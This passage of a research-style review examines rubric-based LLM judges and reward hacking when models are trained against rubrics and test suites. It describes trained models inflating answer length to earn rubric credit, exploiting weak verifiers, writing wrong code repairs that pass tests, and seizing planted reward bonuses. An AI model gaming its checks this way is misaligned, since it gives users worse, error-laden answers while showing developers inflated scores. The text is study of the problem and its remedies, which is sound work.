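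However, RuVerBench is an easier test than most reviewing. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous, called for a subjective preference or depended on missing information, so few tacit standards would have remained. On a different set of criteria for research reports, *Autorubric* (2026) found only moderate agreement between two LLM judges, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.57 depending on the criterion's importance. The judges agreed least about the strongest system's reports, where a developer would most need fine distinctions.

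Some judges may hardly use the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers. A judge that applied the criterion should have reversed its verdict too, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of pairs and LLaMA in 32.2%. A small model rewrote the criteria, and some of its rewrites may have been clumsy. Still, rates this low suggest that the verdicts depended largely on a general impression of the answer.

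### From accurate criteria to a wrong verdict

Small errors on single criteria can add up. Suppose a code change meets all ten of a rubric's blockers, and a judge is right about each one 95% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it passes the change is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In a weighted sum the errors partly cancel, so the same judge would distort the result less. How the scores are combined therefore affects how accurate the judge has to be.

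Applying every criterion perfectly would still not make up for choosing the wrong criteria. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 mini agreed strongly with human experts when both graded the same answers against the same rubrics. GPT-5 mini then ranked eight AI models' answers to each task twice, once with an expert-written rubric and once with a rubric from the paper's own automatic method. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.43, although that was better than any rival method achieved. The judge and the answers were the same both times, so the difference came mainly from the rubrics.

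Some of that gap is probably harmless, because the order of eight answers can change a lot when several are about equally good. Tkachenko and colleagues also did not compare two expert rubrics for the same task, which might not have agreed closely either. They did notice that answers written by human experts did not score highly on HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics by physicians. Either the experts omitted things that a good answer needs, or the rubrics reward a thoroughness that a sensible doctor would avoid. In either case, a judge that applied every criterion correctly would still not give those answers high scores.

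### Withholding the verdict

Pan and colleagues propose that a check should return a winner only when the rubric determines one. If developers want more verdicts, they should state the extra trade-off rule openly and measure how often the new verdicts match people's. To estimate the cost, Pan and colleagues used 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, in which people scored two AI models on four criteria and named an overall winner. The error rates below leave out comparisons that the person called a tie:

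| Rule for choosing a winner | Comparisons decided | Wrong winner |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good on every criterion, better on one | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Ahead under every weighting from 20% to 40% per criterion | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| Ahead with equal weights | 87.8% | 1.9% |

Each criterion weighs between 20% and 40%. A model that wins three criteria and loses the fourth therefore always leads, because the three together weigh at least 60% and the fourth at most 40%. If a model wins two criteria, loses one and ties on the other, its lead can fall to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, in which case there is no verdict under the rule.

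In more than three-quarters of the comparisons, the weights did not affect the winner. This helps explain why *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found little gain from changing how a rubric combines its scores, and why equal weights did so well in Dawes's studies. Trade-off rules matter in a minority of cases, so an average over all cases hides their effect.

The strict rule left 6,693 comparisons undecided. Equal weights would have settled 2,978 of these. Excluding ties, they would have picked the model the person preferred about 2,430 times and the other model 291 times. The strict rule thus withholds about eight correct verdicts for every wrong one it avoids. This makes it poorly suited to ranking models on average performance, where occasional errors matter little, but it may suit a check that approves medical advice if somebody is available to decide the undecided cases.

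It might be easier to infer trade-off rules from the raters' own choices. Pan and colleagues took up to four of each MultiPref rater's past verdicts on conflicting pairs and worked out which weights were consistent with them. This settled 110 more of the 4,847 comparisons, but of the 106 that the rater had not called a tie, 16 were decided against the rater's verdict. For two of the 80 raters, no set of weights fitted even the few verdicts used, so their trade-offs may depend on the case rather than on fixed weights.

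The low error rates in HUMAINE also depend on using each person's own criterion scores, which a check never has. In MultiPref, other people's scores led to the wrong winner in 28.8% of the comparisons that the strict rule decided. Withholding verdicts on conflicts does not prevent those errors. Referring a case to a person has the same weakness if that person scores the criteria differently from the people whose standard the check is meant to follow.

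Withheld verdicts are most useful for showing a rubric's owners which conflicts they have not settled. Suppose the calendar library's rubric has one criterion for speed and another for ease of maintenance. A new cache makes the library faster but harder to maintain, so the judge withholds a verdict and the maintainer has to decide. The maintainer could then add a rule that speed justifies extra maintenance only if users have complained, and the judge could decide the next such case alone. But if the rubric had no criterion for maintenance, the cache would be better on speed and equal on everything else, and the judge would accept it.

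## Training: does optimising against a check enlarge what it leaves out?

If the calendar library's maintainer checks one change against a rubric that omits ease of maintenance, the project may get one needless cache. A coding model trained to score well on the same rubric will probably add caches more often, because changes with caches score higher. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a check's score rises while the quality its designers wanted to measure stays level or falls.

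Reward hacking can come from verifier error or from omission. In verifier error, the judge gives an answer credit for a criterion the answer does not meet. In omission, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters or gives it too little weight. A more accurate judge reduces verifier error but does not fix omissions in the rubric.

### From rubric to reward

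In training, the model answers the same question several times. An LLM judge acts as the verifier, the check that supplies the reward, and marks every answer on each criterion. A formula then combines the marks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

R = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe things an answer should have. The second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, so an answer earns credit for avoiding them. The reward R is always between 0 and 1.

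Suppose a rubric has nine criteria for content, each with a weight of 1, and one for factual errors, with a weight of −1. A short, correct answer that meets five content criteria scores (5 + 1) / 10 = 0.6. A long answer that meets eight but contains an error scores (8 + 0) / 10 = 0.8.

A common training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

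Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If the group contains only these two answers, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so A is +1 for the long answer and −1 for the short one. The model learns to write more like the long answer, although the verifier made no mistake. The short answer would score higher only if the error criterion had a weight of more than 3.

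### Verifier error in the Mahmoud study

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using automatically generated rubrics from the RubricHub collection. In each subject they trained the model once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked answers on the same criteria but did not affect training. The weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one on 92% in both subjects.

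The exploitation rate was measured every 25 training steps. It is the share, by criterion weight, of the model's newly gained credit that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak verifier, start of training | Weak verifier, end | Strong verifier, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, the model received undeserved credit more and more often, and its reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With the strong verifier, the rate of undeserved credit showed no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a strong verifier reduces hacking without eliminating it, but a flat rate may be mostly ordinary marking error. A verifier that makes random mistakes will give some undeserved new credit at every step, even if the model has learned nothing about the verifier's weaknesses. The rise under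 the weak verifier is much better evidence of hacking.

The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In one, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In another, the verifier credited a point the answer only implied. In the third, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The two verifiers made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak verifier made about seven times as many.

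The damage also showed on HealthBench, which uses its own physician-written rubrics. The model trained with the weak verifier improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-verifier medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored both higher than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 percentage points.

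*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) shows that some verifiers often give credit for content an answer lacks. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a model delete everything that met it. As verifiers, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. In one example, the rubric required the answer to ask where a patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier marked the criterion as met.

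### A higher rubric score and a worse answer

To look for what the rubric omitted, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original model with answers from the one they had trained on medical questions using the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

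Verifier error can't easily explain this reversal, because the same capable judges gave both sets of verdicts. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
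| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. The model being trained went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

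The imbalance is understandable, because an expert can list the facts a good answer should mention but would struggle to list all the ways an answer could be misleading or off-topic. A human reviewer does not need that second list, because they can object to a fault when they see it.

Longer answers may also do more harm even if the model's error rate stays the same. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met. A model that makes three times as many claims at the same error rate gives a patient three times as many false ones.

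The study has important limits. No doctors or patients compared the answers. The instructions for judging without the rubric also partly determined which faults would matter, because they listed concision as one of five qualities and told the judges to count false claims. Capable judges can also disagree badly about such pairs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, discussed below, reports a similar comparison on science questions, in which one judge preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs and another in 1%. Mahmoud and colleagues' three judges, however, all agreed on the direction of the main changes.

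The study tested omission only on the 7-billion-parameter model, with one training run per setting. Its explanation for the decline is also correlational, because it did not test whether retraining the model with a more balanced rubric would make the decline go away.

### Missing criteria or faulty addition

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal and offers a different explanation. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score for covering the listed points from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to test whether an answer was appropriate for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case.

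This happens because adding up criteria lets easily earned points make up for missing an essential one, as in the *Xpertbench* formula. Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by just 0.3, which is within measurement noise.

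They then retrained the model with the same criteria but combined the marks differently:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

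Shortening the answers hardly helped, so length alone was not the problem. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score recovered nearly 40% of the loss, which is good evidence that adding up separate item scores causes some of it. But such a judge can also mark an answer down for faults the list does not mention, so part of the recovery may come from catching those faults.

The effect also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Optimising against a rubric therefore does not always make answers worse, even when the rubric is incomplete and the marks are simply added. The researchers do not know why writing improved.

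Training can weaken a model's adherence to a standard even when the rubric includes it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat answers into broad qualities and tracked the score for each quality during training. The total score rose steadily while the score for concision fell, although some criteria explicitly asked for it. Those criteria carried little weight, and the model gained more on other criteria by ignoring them. Writing down a tacit standard is not enough to protect it in training if it conflicts with standards that carry more weight.

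### Test suites as rewards

Coding models often train on test suites, which are less prone to misreading than an LLM judge but can still leave out a lot. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 programming tasks that had passed the usual validation, which confirms that the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the correct repair. An AI agent then tried to write plausible but wrong repairs. On 5,351 tasks (30%), it wrote one that passed every test and would have earned full reward.

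They strengthened the tests for 4,889 of these tasks and trained the same 4-billion-parameter model twice, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of the problems by step 200, while the model trained with the original tests had not exceeded 55.5% by step 350. During training, however, the model with the original tests looked more successful. It had mastered 40.9% of its tasks by step 250, compared with 29.0% for the model with the stronger tests. Some of that apparent mastery was presumably wrong code that passed the original tests.

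Training on the weaker tests still improved the model, which had solved about 47% of the benchmark beforehand. What the tests left out only slowed its progress, whereas omissions in the medical experiments reversed progress. This is probably because correct code was often still the easiest way to pass, while medical answers could gain points by adding material that made them worse.

SWE-bench Verified also relies on tests. Maintainers reject some code that passes tests because it lacks other qualities, and the comparison does not show what happened to those qualities. Rewarding them directly has its own problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes a system that produced empty code or comments when it was rewarded for quality alone. The review found no well-documented study that used a model of readability and maintainability as a training reward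 and then measured those qualities independently.

Adding tests does not necessarily help either. *CodeLift* (2026) points out that one difficult test or a hundred trivial ones may cover the same function. A reward based on the share of tests passed can therefore give a nearly useless repair a high score.

The training runs in these studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial models. Among larger models, METR found that quality alone accounted for more of Claude Opus 4's failures than of its predecessor's. Training on tests might explain this, but METR did not study how Anthropic trained either model. A more capable model may find it easier to earn rewards without exploiting gaps in a check, but it may also be better at finding those gaps.

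### One check compared with a training loop

The ten-criterion example can show how much training enlarges an omission. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are long and contain an error, and the other 95% are short and correct. The check gives the long, wrong answers higher scores, but scoring alone leaves them at 5% of what the model writes. If a developer has the model write 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be long and wrong 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56% of the time.

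Training changes what the model writes in the first place. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual objective, which is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The mathematical solution multiplies the original odds of a long answer by

e^((0.8 − 0.6)/β).

A smaller β means stronger optimisation:

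| β | Share of long answers with an error |
|---|---|
| Before training | 5% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 74% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% |

Real training usually stops before it reaches this solution, and real answers come in more than two kinds. But the check leaves out the same thing in every row, and only the strength of the optimisation differs.

Optimising against a rubric also limits how far Dawes's results apply. Equal weights predicted students' grades well, but the students had not adjusted their test scores to suit his formula, whereas a model in training can change the features that the rubric counts. For example, the number of relevant facts mentioned may be a good indicator of quality in ordinary medical answers but a poor one after thousands of training steps that reward mentioning them.

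Models find some omissions more easily than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for an irrelevant feature to a judge's scores. On instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting a bonus for certain words at around step 116 and one for praising its own answer at around step 478. The words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, and self-praise less often. Across all six runs in which hacking occurred, models tended to exploit a feature sooner if it was more associated with good answers. If this holds generally, the most dangerous omissions involve faults that usually accompany good work, such as the length that comes with thoroughness.

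Judgments about whether each part of an answer is warranted, and whether the answer works as a whole, therefore suffer most when a rubric is used for training. Nearly every addition to an answer has some chance of earning credit, and few rubrics deduct points for a paragraph or a medical test that should not be there. Judgments about trade-offs also suffer, because the model learns to give up whatever loses it the fewest points. Noticing what is missing fares much better, because rubrics are good at listing missing items. Completeness was the only quality that improved in the Mahmoud study.

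The problem of missing context probably gets worse more slowly. If neither the model nor the verifier has any record that the calendar library once dropped a cache, training can't teach the model to exploit that fact. But it can still teach the model to add caches in general, or to guess confidently where a careful reviewer would ask.

### How well the remedies work

Stronger verifiers have the clearest benefit. In the Mahmoud study, using the strong verifier reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining decline is what one would expect if omission caused it. Developers can also require evidence for each criterion they credit. Fan and Yoon's verifier scores whether an answer meets a criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, then uses the lowest score. Removing these evidence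 checks lowered results by 1.2 points on one medical benchmark and 2.6 on another.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried ignoring a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the model can't rely on any one criterion. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and tracked quality with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the stronger judge's scores for their 8-billion-parameter model:

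| | Best score during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but did not prevent it. Stopping training at the right moment would have helped more, since even with the full rubric the best score was higher than the late average with dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did worse than applying no remedy, with a late average of 27.0 in medicine.

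Dropout also can't supply a missing standard. In the ten-criterion example, suppose the long answer meets all five of the short answer's content criteria and three more. If a coin toss decides whether each criterion counts, the long answer wins 69% of the time, the two tie 25% of the time, and the short answer wins 6%. Xia and colleagues made the model compete separately on each broad quality, which protects neglected standards such as concision. Their method did better than dropout on chat and science, and about equally well on medicine, where the rubrics were more balanced.

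Another remedy is to update the criteria as the model changes. Fan and Yoon revised the wording and weights of their rubrics after each stage of training, based on the model's current mistakes. On a difficult part of HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary training with a fixed rubric and 13.0 with their full method. However, a different training algorithm reached 13.3 with a fixed rubric. When they retrained the model using only the final, revised rubric, it scored 9.0. They suggest that the benefit came from matching the rubric to the model's mistakes at each stage, not simply from ending up with a better rubric. Each result comes from a single run.

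Their revisions could clarify existing requirements but not add new ones, so the method does more to reduce verifier error than omission. Allowing new requirements would help only if somebody recognised what was missing. It would also risk the feedback loops that Shan and Shao describe, in which the criteria drift along with the model, as some of Hasanbeig and colleagues' spreadsheet rubrics did. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing rubrics before training, on the grounds that remedies applied during training leave the rubrics' defects in place.

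Training records can reveal some hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel. But the gap measures only how fully the model has absorbed the rubric, so a model that had perfectly absorbed an incomplete rubric would appear to be doing well.

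Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searches training logs for signs of hacking. The bonuses they planted are useful for testing it because the researchers can establish roughly when the hacking began. Ordinary omissions are harder to detect, since nobody knows beforehand which feature to look for. Training records can also understate a decline in performance. Once their model had mastered a task, Liu and colleagues stopped retesting it and counted it as solved. Over 200 steps, the model's benchmark score fell by 13.4%, while its adjusted training reward fell by only 3.4%.

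The remaining remedy is to bring back overall judgment. Xia and colleagues used a reward model trained on comparisons between whole answers. On a chat benchmark, the average score late in training was 67.4 with the rubric alone, 77.1 with the comparison model alone and 79.6 with both. The benchmark also uses an LLM judge to compare whole answers, so it probably favours this kind of reward. Even so, the result suggests that learned overall judgments capture something useful that the rubric misses.

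None of these experiments tested periodic overall judgments by people, though these could address omission most directly. At intervals, people could compare the current model's answers with the original's, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. They would not have to score every training answer. If they had no preference, they would choose the original in 35 or more of 50 pairs only about 0.3% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for such a result. At ten minutes a pair, each round of 50 would take one person a little over eight hours.

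The comparisons would have to start early, because in one set of medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. The reviewers would also have to know enough to notice false claims, since a lay reader might well prefer the longer answer for the same reason it scores higher on the rubric.
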